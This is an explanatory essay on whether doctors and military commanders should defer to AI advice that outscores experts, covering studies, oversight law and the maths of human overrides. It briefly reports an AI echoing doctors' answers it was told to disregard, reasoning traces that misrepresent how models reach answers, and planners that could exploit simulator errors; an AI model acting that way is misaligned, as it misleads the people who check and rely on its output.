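# Deferring to AI advice that is better than expert judgement: medicine, military command and who holds control

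## What does it mean to defer to an AI, and what does it mean to stay in control?

Deferring to artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting a machine's conclusion because the machine gave it, not because one has checked the reasons. People often defer to human experts, as when a patient takes the pills a doctor prescribes. Experts now face the same choice, because hospitals use software that reads scans and suggests treatments, and armed forces use software that recommends targets and plans. Some of this software is more accurate than the professionals it advises, and they often cannot follow how it reached a recommendation. People disagree about whether doctors, commanders and political leaders should, or even must, take such advice, and about who really decides once taking it is routine.

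*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a CT scan that a doctor judges normal but an AI system flags as abnormal. Calling this a disagreement means only that the system's output differs from the doctor's judgement, without implying that the software has opinions. The case raises three questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others: what the doctor should believe about the scan, what she should do next, and who has the right to decide (she, the patient or the hospital).

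### Believing, acting and deciding

Suppose the doctor looks again at the spot the software marked and now sees a thin line of blood. She has not deferred to the software, because she changed her mind after checking for herself. She would be deferring if she still couldn't tell after a second look and concluded that there was a bleed only because the software had flagged one.

Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the software is better placed than she is to judge this sort of scan. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls such a source an epistemic authority ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). On the definition he adopts, a source is an authority for a particular person, domain and time, so the same program might be an authority for a trainee on the night shift but not for the specialist who checks the trainee's work in the morning. Philosophers disagree about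 whether an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons (preemption) or count as one weighty reason among them (the total evidence view).

A doctor's actions need not match her beliefs. She may think a scan is probably normal and still ask a colleague to read it tonight, because a missed bleed can kill. The gap between belief and action is wider when she chooses a treatment. Pozzi and her co-authors imagine a 75-year-old patient, short of breath, with chronic kidney disease, a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The doctor, Dr Parker, and a hypothetical AI agree about the clot, but the AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker prefers no drug and close monitoring, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears a haemorrhage. Both courses are cautious, but they guard against different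 dangers, and a more accurate reading of the scan would not show which danger to accept.

Dr Parker might also settle on a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the AI first proposed. This is an override in the plain sense of a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues resist calling it one, because the AI's output did change what she prescribed.

The right to decide is also separate from good judgement, since the person who holds it may be the worst judge of what to do. The patient may refuse the drug even if Dr Parker and the software both favour it. Among professionals, published rules mostly leave the final decision to a human. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association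 (AMA) have issued similar guidance. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such texts don't specify when a doctor should use this power. That criticism is fair if the texts are read as guidance on what to do, but less so if they only establish who decides.

One party can also make a decision while another answers for the result. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on an AMA brief that gives doctors, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities.

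### Permission and duty

A doctor who is only permitted to follow the AI does no wrong whether she follows it or overrides it, but one who has a duty to follow it needs an excuse for each override. Writers on the subject often say "should" without saying whether they mean a permission or a duty, or where the duty would come from.

An epistemic duty is a duty about what to believe. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues discuss, hold that a doctor who meets this duty will align her verdict with that of a superior AI. They add that this will violate central tenets of patient-centred medicine. On their account, her epistemic duty can therefore conflict with her duty to her patient.

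Her second obligation is a moral one to the person who bears the consequences, much like a commander's obligation to the civilians near a target. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, recall academic panels that debated whether it might be "ethically indefensible" not to consult AI about a patient's care. A duty to consult AI is much weaker than a duty to follow it, because a doctor could meet the first and still override the advice every time.

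Legal duties come from statutes and courts. A doctor must meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. An attacker in war must take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to verify targets and spare civilians. Neither standard includes a duty to obey a machine, but the law can still create pressure to do so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who depart from an AI's advice are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who has read that may follow the software to protect herself.

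Clinicians can have the right to disagree with decision software but little protection when they do, as in California. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), in autumn 2026 the state left professional judgement with the clinician, but the governor vetoed a bill on protection for clinicians who override the software.

Employers can require staff to act on an AI's advice even when no law does. Scientific American describes an emergency-room nurse named Hart, whose patient had set off an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not handle the volume and that her lungs might fill with fluid. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the order, and Hart refused. Euronews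 (2025) reports that a doctor then stepped in and the patient received a slow infusion instead of the large dose in the hospital's protocol. The alert may have been right about sepsis, but the treatment that the protocol attached to it was dangerous for this patient.

### In, on and off the loop

A decision support system makes a recommendation and leaves the formal decision to a person. In a hybrid, a human and an AI decide together, and the human can overrule the AI. Military writers describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle from information to action, and a similar scheme has now appeared in medicine. On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law that sorts clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026).

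| Position | The human's part | Pentagon category for weapons | Class in Utah's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve each action | Semi-autonomous: engages only targets or target groups that an operator selected | Assistive: takes no clinical action without a provider's decision |
| On the loop | May step in to stop an action | Operator-supervised autonomous | Directive: acts under a written protocol before a provider reviews |
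| Off the loop | Has no part in the action | Autonomous: selects and engages targets without further intervention | Integrated autonomous: diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review |

The match is rough because a clinician who reviews a directive system's action afterwards may come too late to stop it, whereas an operator on the loop is supposed to be watching. Off-the-loop medicine also has advocates, including the Cicero Institute, a policy group that has written a model bill to license companies to treat patients through AI without human supervision of each case. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

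The human operator's role depends partly on how people choose to use a machine, not only on what the machine can do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed the drone with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts a human in the loop.

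American policy does not require that position, although officials often say it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has deliberately left the phrase vague, arguing that the right level depends on the environment.

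Approval of each action does not guarantee control either. Witnesses told Congress this in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over the decision. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, a UC Davis nurse who doubted a sepsis alert said of the protocol, "I just have to do it", and the test came back negative. The medical centre replied that it recommends such protocols without requiring them, and that its doctors and nurses have final authority. Both statements can be accurate if the hospital was describing formal authority and the nurse real authority. Utah's draft tries to narrow this gap by defining meaningful review to require that a licensed provider evaluate "the specific output for the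 specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

Human review of an AI's advice can fail in several ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when one knows it to be more accurate. A reviewer with this tendency has real control but uses it badly. Deskilling, the loss of a human skill because a machine now does the task, happens more slowly, and it leaves the reviewer with the right to override the machine but unable to tell when she should.

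Opacity makes each of these harder to correct. A system is opaque when its user cannot follow or check how it gets from input to recommendation. Language models can be opaque even when they print out their reasoning. Lack and colleagues cite studies in which the printed steps did not faithfully represent the process behind the answer. A doctor can still check whether the printed argument is sound on its own. If it is, she has her own reason to accept the recommendation and no longer needs to defer.

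### What "superhuman" leaves open

A system is superhuman on a defined task if it is more accurate than the best human experts by a stated measure. It can still make mistakes, and it may not be better than experts at neighbouring tasks. Because the measure is an average over many cases, it also doesn't guarantee that the system's advice is better in a particular case.

Bleeding inside the skull is a useful example because hospitals have counted how often programs and doctors disagree about it. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three programs on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, of which 176 showed a bleed. The best program found 90.3 per cent of the bleeds and correctly cleared 99.0 per cent of the scans without one. About 80 per cent of the scans it flagged did show a bleed.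 The first human reader, typically a radiologist in training, found 86.4 per cent of the bleeds, and the second, a board-certified radiologist, found 95.5 per cent. The program did slightly better than the first reader, by a margin that chance could explain, and worse than the second.

That 80 per cent doesn't apply to a doctor who has already read the scan as normal, because most of the program's correct flags fell on bleeds that the first reader had also seen. The first readers missed 24 bleeds, and the program caught 17 of them. It also raised 39 false alarms, of which as many as 21 may have fallen on scans that the first reader also wrongly called positive. So when the first reader saw no bleed and the program flagged one, the program was right in 17 of between 35 and 56 cases, or 30 to 49 per cent. A program can score higher than a doctor overall and still be wrong in most disagreements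 of this kind, because bleeds are rare and the doctor has already caught most of them.

The figure also varies from place to place. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, tested software from the same company on 2,153 scans in Geneva. It flagged 6 of the 12 bleeds that the residents (doctors in specialist training) had missed, and 101 scans with no bleed. When it flagged a scan that a resident had passed as normal, it was right about 6 per cent of the time. That is still a high chance of a bleed in the skull, and quite possibly enough to order another reading.

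The Stockholm scans date from 2022, and newer software may well do better. The doctor will still need to know how often the software is right when it disagrees with doctors like her, which an overall accuracy figure does not measure.

### Why compare medicine with command

Medicine and military command already share ideas. The phrase "meaningful human control" began in debates about autonomous weapons and has since moved into writing on health care. In both fields, a decision can kill, and the person who makes it draws authority from long training and is personally accountable for it.

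Both professions also value a kind of judgement that is hard to put into words. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) defend what the Prussian theorist Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a practised commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. They argue that automation bias replaces it with deference. Pozzi and colleagues make a similar case for the doctor's trained gut feeling. How good these faculties are is an empirical question, and the two fields differ on it.

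Doctors can often find out later who was right. The Stockholm researchers had experts re-examine all 385 scans that any reader or program had called positive or doubtful. Nobody can rerun a battle with the plan the commander turned down. She also has worse information and less time than a doctor. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists misclassified objects, fabricated outputs, stress and compressed timelines among the conditions in which she receives AI advice. Even in medicine, follow-up can show how often blood thinners cause a haemorrhage, but not how much risk Dr Parker's patient ought to accept.

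A commander also faces an adversary. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the original approval still applies to each of them. Unlike a blood clot, an enemy can hide and can study the software that looks for it, so a good record in past battles may be a poorer guide to the next battle than a good record on past scans is to the next scan.

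Consent differs too. Dr Parker's patient can question the advice and refuse the drug, and the people living near a target cannot.

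## In which decisions is AI already better than the experts it advises?

AI is now more accurate than experienced general doctors at diagnosing difficult cases from written information. Its treatment plans also score higher when examiners mark them against guidelines or an expert checklist. But a large trial that followed patients found no clear benefit to them when their clinicians had AI advice. There is little comparable evidence on military command.

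### Diagnosis

The test closest to ordinary hospital work used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave these records to o1, a language model from OpenAI, and to two experienced hospital doctors. All three listed the most likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from the model, and they could rarely guess. The table gives the share of patients for whom a list included the right diagnosis or a very close one.

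| Point in the stay | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, when staff know least, the model was right about nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. By the time patients were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two, which chance could explain. Everyone in the study worked from text, whereas a doctor in the department can also see how ill a patient looks. Emergency staff also spend much of their effort on a different question, which is where the patient should go and what to do right now. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, also acknowledges in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done less well with the records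 of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate program gives each finding only when asked. Their system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the hypotheses, for example, and another argues against the leading one. MAI-DxO solved 80 per cent of the cases, or 85.5 per cent with a looser budget for tests. Twenty-one general doctors from the United States and Britain tried the 56 newest cases and averaged 20 per cent, and the best reached 41 per cent.

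Those doctors were at a disadvantage. The researchers barred them from looking anything up, partly because the answers were online, and a general practitioner would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease that isn't there. Such false alarms were why the Stockholm and Geneva bleed-detection programs were so often wrong when they disagreed with a doctor.

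A newer version of the work, published in Science on 22 October 2026, showed a smaller lead over physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, down from four times in the earlier paper. The system's own score barely changed, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) puts it at 83 per cent. The human score seems to depend a good deal on how researchers set up the contest.

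Interviewing a patient is a different skill from solving a written case. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's AMIE, a language model adapted for medical conversation, against 20 primary care doctors in 159 simulated consultations with actors. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 78 per cent of consultations and the doctors' in 66 per cent, according to the tables accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine. Both AMIE and the doctors had to type, which the doctors were not used to doing with patients.

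AMIE lost its lead over doctors when it was tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had 100 people chat with AMIE in the days before an appointment at a Boston clinic. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each final diagnosis, and AMIE had listed it in 90 per cent of cases. Assessors who did not know which list was whose found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors'. But the comparison favoured the doctors, who could question and examine the patient themselves and had received AMIE's transcript, including its suggested diagnoses, before the visit.

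### Treatment

AI has outscored doctors on treatment decisions too. For their Science paper, Brodeur and colleagues also gave an early version of o1 five written cases with questions about what to do next. It earned 89 per cent of the available marks. In an earlier experiment, doctors who could use their usual reference works had earned 34 per cent on the same cases. But five cases are very few, and the marks came from a checklist that 25 experts had helped to develop. A doctor who answers briefly may lose marks for steps that she would have taken but didn't write down.

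Two papers in Nature in June 2026 went further and tested AI on managing whole cases. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, compared a new version of AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 scenarios of three visits each, again with actors and by text. Both sides could consult clinical guidelines. Specialists judged 95 per cent of AMIE's plans appropriate after the first visit, compared with 72 per cent of the doctors'. By the third visit, the figures were 98 and 81 per cent. On a separate written test about medicines, AMIE did better than the doctors on the harder questions even when both could look things up, but still got 42 per cent of those questions wrong.

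In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built MIRA, an agent that works inside a mock hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient, whose answers come from a real patient's notes, then orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. On 311 emergency cases covering eight conditions, MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for four board-certified doctors. It also requested 53.5 per cent of the procedures that the real patients had undergone, while the doctors requested 38.3 per cent. Both MIRA and the doctors had trouble with pneumonia and urinary infections, which are among the most common reasons for an emergency visit.

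MIRA ordered about half of the blood tests in the original records, while the doctors ordered little more than a quarter. Wei Xing, a mathematician at Sheffield, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models* (2026) that the extra information could by itself explain MIRA's higher accuracy. The doctors could have ordered the same tests, so choosing them was arguably part of MIRA's skill. In a simulation, however, an extra test costs nothing and no patient has to wait for the result.

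The examiners' standard for good treatment is a harder problem. Julie Jacko, who works on health informatics at Edinburgh, points out in the same Science Media Centre collection that MIRA gained credit for reproducing what a hospital had once done, which need not have been the best care. She also objects that AMIE's designers built it to retrieve guidelines and then scored it largely on following them. Many of AMIE's gains came from writing more complete and precise plans. In an example from the cardiologist Eric Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* (2026), a doctor wrote "give an antibiotic", while AMIE named the drug, the dose and the number of days, and added a reminder to check for a penicillin allergy. That detail helps whoever has to carry out the plan, but it doesn't show that the doctor would have chosen the wrong drug.

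Topol also objects that guidelines cannot allow for one patient's fears, past experiences or costs. Dr Parker's patient, who fears a haemorrhage, is one such patient. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) similarly argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. The examiners' scores from simulations are evidence against this claim. The Boston clinic study supports it somewhat, since assessors there found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, though no safer.

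### Better than which doctors?

None of these studies compared AI with the best specialists in the relevant field, so none shows that it is superhuman in the strict sense. The emergency study compared the model with two doctors, and the main comparison with MIRA used four. The emergency study first circulated as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but Science published it without "superhuman" in the title. In the Science version, the model had no clear lead in spotting the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On a separate set of only six diagnostic cases, it scored 97 per cent to the doctors' 74, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

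On the definition Lange adopts, though, the system only has to be better placed than the doctor deciding whether to defer, not superhuman. The results make a fair case for deferring when a general doctor faces a rare disease or an emergency doctor is doing triage, and a much weaker one when the doctor is a specialist in the relevant field.

Results for one system are also a poor guide to another. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, an assistant for the public, underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of true emergencies. MIRA, by contrast, erred towards caution in a test with 40 cases of a clot in the lung, admitting all 20 patients who needed a hospital bed and 6 of the 20 who could have gone home. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that on NOHARM, a benchmark built on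 100 real requests for specialist advice, the recommendations of 31 language models could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of cases. A model's scores on general medical tests only moderately predicted how safe its advice was.

The published scores probably understate what current models can do. OpenAI released the early version of o1 in September 2024, and Dominic Oliver, a researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that the work on MIRA and AMIE was roughly two years old when it was published. Models can improve a lot in two years. The early o1 scored 89 per cent on the five treatment cases, while its predecessor GPT-4 had scored 42 per cent. But using a stronger model would not fix the weaknesses of a test that relies on actors, typed answers and a checklist.

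### Do patients do better?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without advice from a language model. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate favoured the AI, with 23 per cent lower odds of failure. The plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial is compatible with a useful benefit and with none.

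Reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had the AI. But failure was so rare in both groups that any resulting benefit to patients' health would be hard to detect. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that detecting a modest gain in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also measured the decisions of officers with AI advice rather than those of the AI alone, and in a sample of the most serious alerts, officers fully followed the advice only a fifth of the time.

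### Why evidence on command is thin

Every medical result so far relied on checking answers against a reference, such as a final diagnosis, a hospital record or a panel's agreed view. Military planners usually have only a panel's view. To score a plan that nobody carried out, they would need a model of combat accurate enough to substitute for the result of a real battle.

The classic combat models are Lanchester's equations, which predict losses from the numbers on each side. In the version for aimed fire, each army shrinks in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it: d*A*/d*t* = −*βB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*, where *A* and *B* are the sizes of the two forces and *α* and *β* measure how deadly each force's fire is. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) tested several versions on daily records from those two Second World War battles.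 None of the basic versions fitted well, and several did about equally badly. An AI that learns to plan in a simulator based on equations like these may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and nobody would find out before the war.

Real wars provide little data for correcting military AI. Large hospitals treat pneumonia every day, but modern armies seldom fight each other, and the weapons have changed by the next war. The enemy may also have learned to fool the software, for example with decoys.

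AI has beaten experts most clearly at tasks with known physics and an obvious winner. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged five simulated dogfights between an experienced F-16 pilot and a program by the company Heron Systems, and the program won all five. The program had perfect information about where its opponent was, which no pilot has in the air. DARPA later put AI in control of a real jet and flew it against a crewed F-16, but did not disclose who won.

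A dogfight tests flying and shooting, but a commander's work is mostly planning. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had a language model write battle plans and ran them in StarCraft II, a commercial video game, where they could count the casualties on each side. This gives each plan a clear score, but the score only measures how well the plan works in the game.

The US Air Force has compared software with its own officers in a series of experiments called DASH. In one 2025 experiment, the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the officers took about 16 minutes to produce three. A general involved said afterwards that not all of the software's options were workable. In a later round, by the Air Force's account, 97 per cent of the options from the best software were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of those from human teams. This is the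 strongest sign so far that AI may be better at part of a staff's job. However, the 97 per cent figure is for the best program, not a typical one, and "viable" means that a unit could carry out the option, which is a much lower standard than defeating an enemy who is trying to counter it.

### What would justify calling a system better?

For medicine, Topol proposes a randomised trial with three groups of patients: one that AI manages from start to finish, one that doctors manage alone, and one that both manage together. The trial would measure what patients care about. But judging by the Kenyan figures, it would have to be very large, and its models would be out of date before it ended.

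An easier approach is to test narrower decisions on ordinary patients, including healthy ones, and to compare the AI with doctors who have their usual tools and specialise in the relevant field. The results should also show how often the system was right when it disagreed with the doctor. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026) describes a way to get trustworthy answers without waiting to see whether patients recover. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after AI feedback. Doctors on site saw and treated the same patients and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common diseases. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, which on its own shows that the AI persuaded them but not that its advice was right.

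In military command, the case that AI is better than experts has to start with the parts of a plan that can be checked. Whether a bridge will bear a tank, how much fuel an advance needs and whether an object in a photograph is a launcher all have answers, so the software's accuracy can be measured on each. Testing whole plans would take many war games against human opponents who know they face an AI and have every incentive to fool it. The games would need to use several different combat models, so that a win does not depend on one simulator's errors. Staffs could also record the software's forecasts alongside their own before each real operation and score both afterwards. A system that did better on all these tests would have shown that it predicts better than the staff and beats it in war games. Whether its plan for a particular battle was better than the one the commander preferred would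 still be a matter of judgement, because only one of the two would ever be tried.

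## When the AI is better, does a human who can overrule it help?

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about patients and gets 950 right. A doctor checks the answers and overrides 60 of them. With only two possible answers, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If she is right in 20 of the 60, she corrects 20 mistakes and makes 40 new ones, so accuracy falls from 95 to 93 per cent. If she is right in 40, accuracy rises to 97 per cent. She improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right.

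To break even, a doctor has to be right in half of her overrides. Only one in 20 of the AI's answers is wrong, so she has to pick out wrong answers at ten times the rate of chance. If she overrode 60 of 1,000 answers at random, she would be right about three times and would lower accuracy from 95 to 89.6 per cent. Breaking even gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, a doctor who overrides three of its answers will lower accuracy even if one of the three is the mistake.

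### What to do when the doctor and the AI disagree

Suppose the doctor answers the questions by herself first and gets 85 per cent right. Suppose also that her mistakes are independent of the AI's, so neither is more likely to be wrong on a case when the other is. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.15, or 14.25 per cent, of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.85, or 4.25 per cent. They therefore disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases, and the AI is right in 77 per cent of those. If she knows nothing else about a case, she should believe the AI.

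In practice, the AI and the doctor often get the same cases wrong, because a blurred scan or a vague history is hard for everyone. This overlap makes the AI even more likely to be right when they disagree. If 30 of the AI's 50 mistakes are on cases that the doctor also gets wrong, the AI is right in 120 of their 140 disagreements, or 86 per cent.

However, 77 per cent is an average across two very different kinds of disagreement. Suppose software uses the notes of 1,000 people with head injuries to predict which of them have a bleed inside the skull. A hundred of them do, and the accuracy figures of 95 and 85 per cent apply both to patients with a bleed and to those without.

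- The AI predicts a bleed and the doctor does not in about 52 cases. About 14 of these patients have a bleed, so the AI is right 27 per cent of the time.
- The doctor suspects a bleed and the AI's answer is "clear" in about 132 cases. About 4 of these patients have a bleed, so the AI is right 97 per cent of the time.

The first kind of disagreement is the one that the Stockholm and Geneva researchers counted.

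The doctor's decision should also depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose missing a bleed is 50 times as bad as ordering a needless scan. If *p* is the chance of a bleed, a scan is worthwhile when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51, about 2 per cent. Among the 132 patients whom only the doctor suspects of having a bleed, the chance is about 3 per cent. She should accept that the AI is almost certainly right that any one of them has no bleed, but still order the scan.

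Her opinion matters here even though she is less accurate than the AI. Given only the AI's answer of "clear", the chance of a bleed is about 0.6 per cent, too low to justify a scan. Her own suspicion raises it above the threshold. In principle, the software could do the same calculation if somebody entered her suspicion as a finding, so this is an argument for using her judgement but not necessarily for giving her the final decision.

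If she scans all 132 patients, she finds 4 bleeds and orders 128 needless scans, which is worthwhile at 50 to 1. But if a study counted each scan as a diagnosis of a bleed, it would record 4 right overrides and 128 wrong ones, and she would appear to have made the AI's results much worse. Most of the experiments below measure accuracy or test marks, so they could miss this kind of benefit.

### What happens in experiments

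Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments covered many tasks besides medicine. The researchers compared results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

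The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October 2026, the agents had collected results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| People working with AI, compared with | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
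|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, the people or the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second row for 2026 is less certain than the first because only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone.

The 2024 finding most relevant to deference is that when the AI was better than people, the two together did worse than the AI alone (−0.54), although they did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46). Another team's results show the same pattern in two experiments that shared a layout and used an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. When identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues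 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they had no good way of telling which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

These results are averages over very different experiments, many of which used paid online volunteers. Experts may know their own limits better than volunteers do. In over 95 per cent of the human–AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision and could overrule the AI in any case for any reason. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, so the results provide little evidence about more selective ways of using human judgement.

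A 2025 review of 52 studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which also summarises the review, reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed over to the other.

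Two trials on the same set of written cases suggest that design can matter a good deal. In the first, from 2024, doctors with a language model scored 76 per cent, only two points more than doctors without one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided doctors.

The second trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, involved seventy American doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with them. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82 per cent after seeing the AI's. With ordinary reference works alone, doctors scored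 75 per cent. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores.

So these doctors, who had the final say, did not score clearly better or worse than the AI alone. But the trial had only six cases, and the AI's own score came from a sample of 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Much of the doctors' gain came from avoiding very poor answers. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after they saw it and fell in 8 per cent.

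Everett and colleagues also found that the AI was copying the doctors. When it gave its opinion second, it had already been given the doctor's answers and told to disregard them. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. The AI's agreement is much weaker evidence that the doctor is right if it has already seen the doctor's answers.

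In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After choosing an answer, each doctor saw the answer of a program called CORA, with extracts from its sources, and could then keep or change their own. Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. CORA's answers were right 87.5 per cent of the time, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had copied all of them.

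In 219 of the decisions, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them (78 per cent), close to the 77 per cent in the made-up example. The doctors kept their own answer in 92 of the 219 and were right in 31, about a third, which is well below the break-even point of half. Keeping their own answer in these cases accounts for most of the gap between their final score and CORA's. These were exam questions, though, and the doctors knew nothing about the patient that CORA did not.

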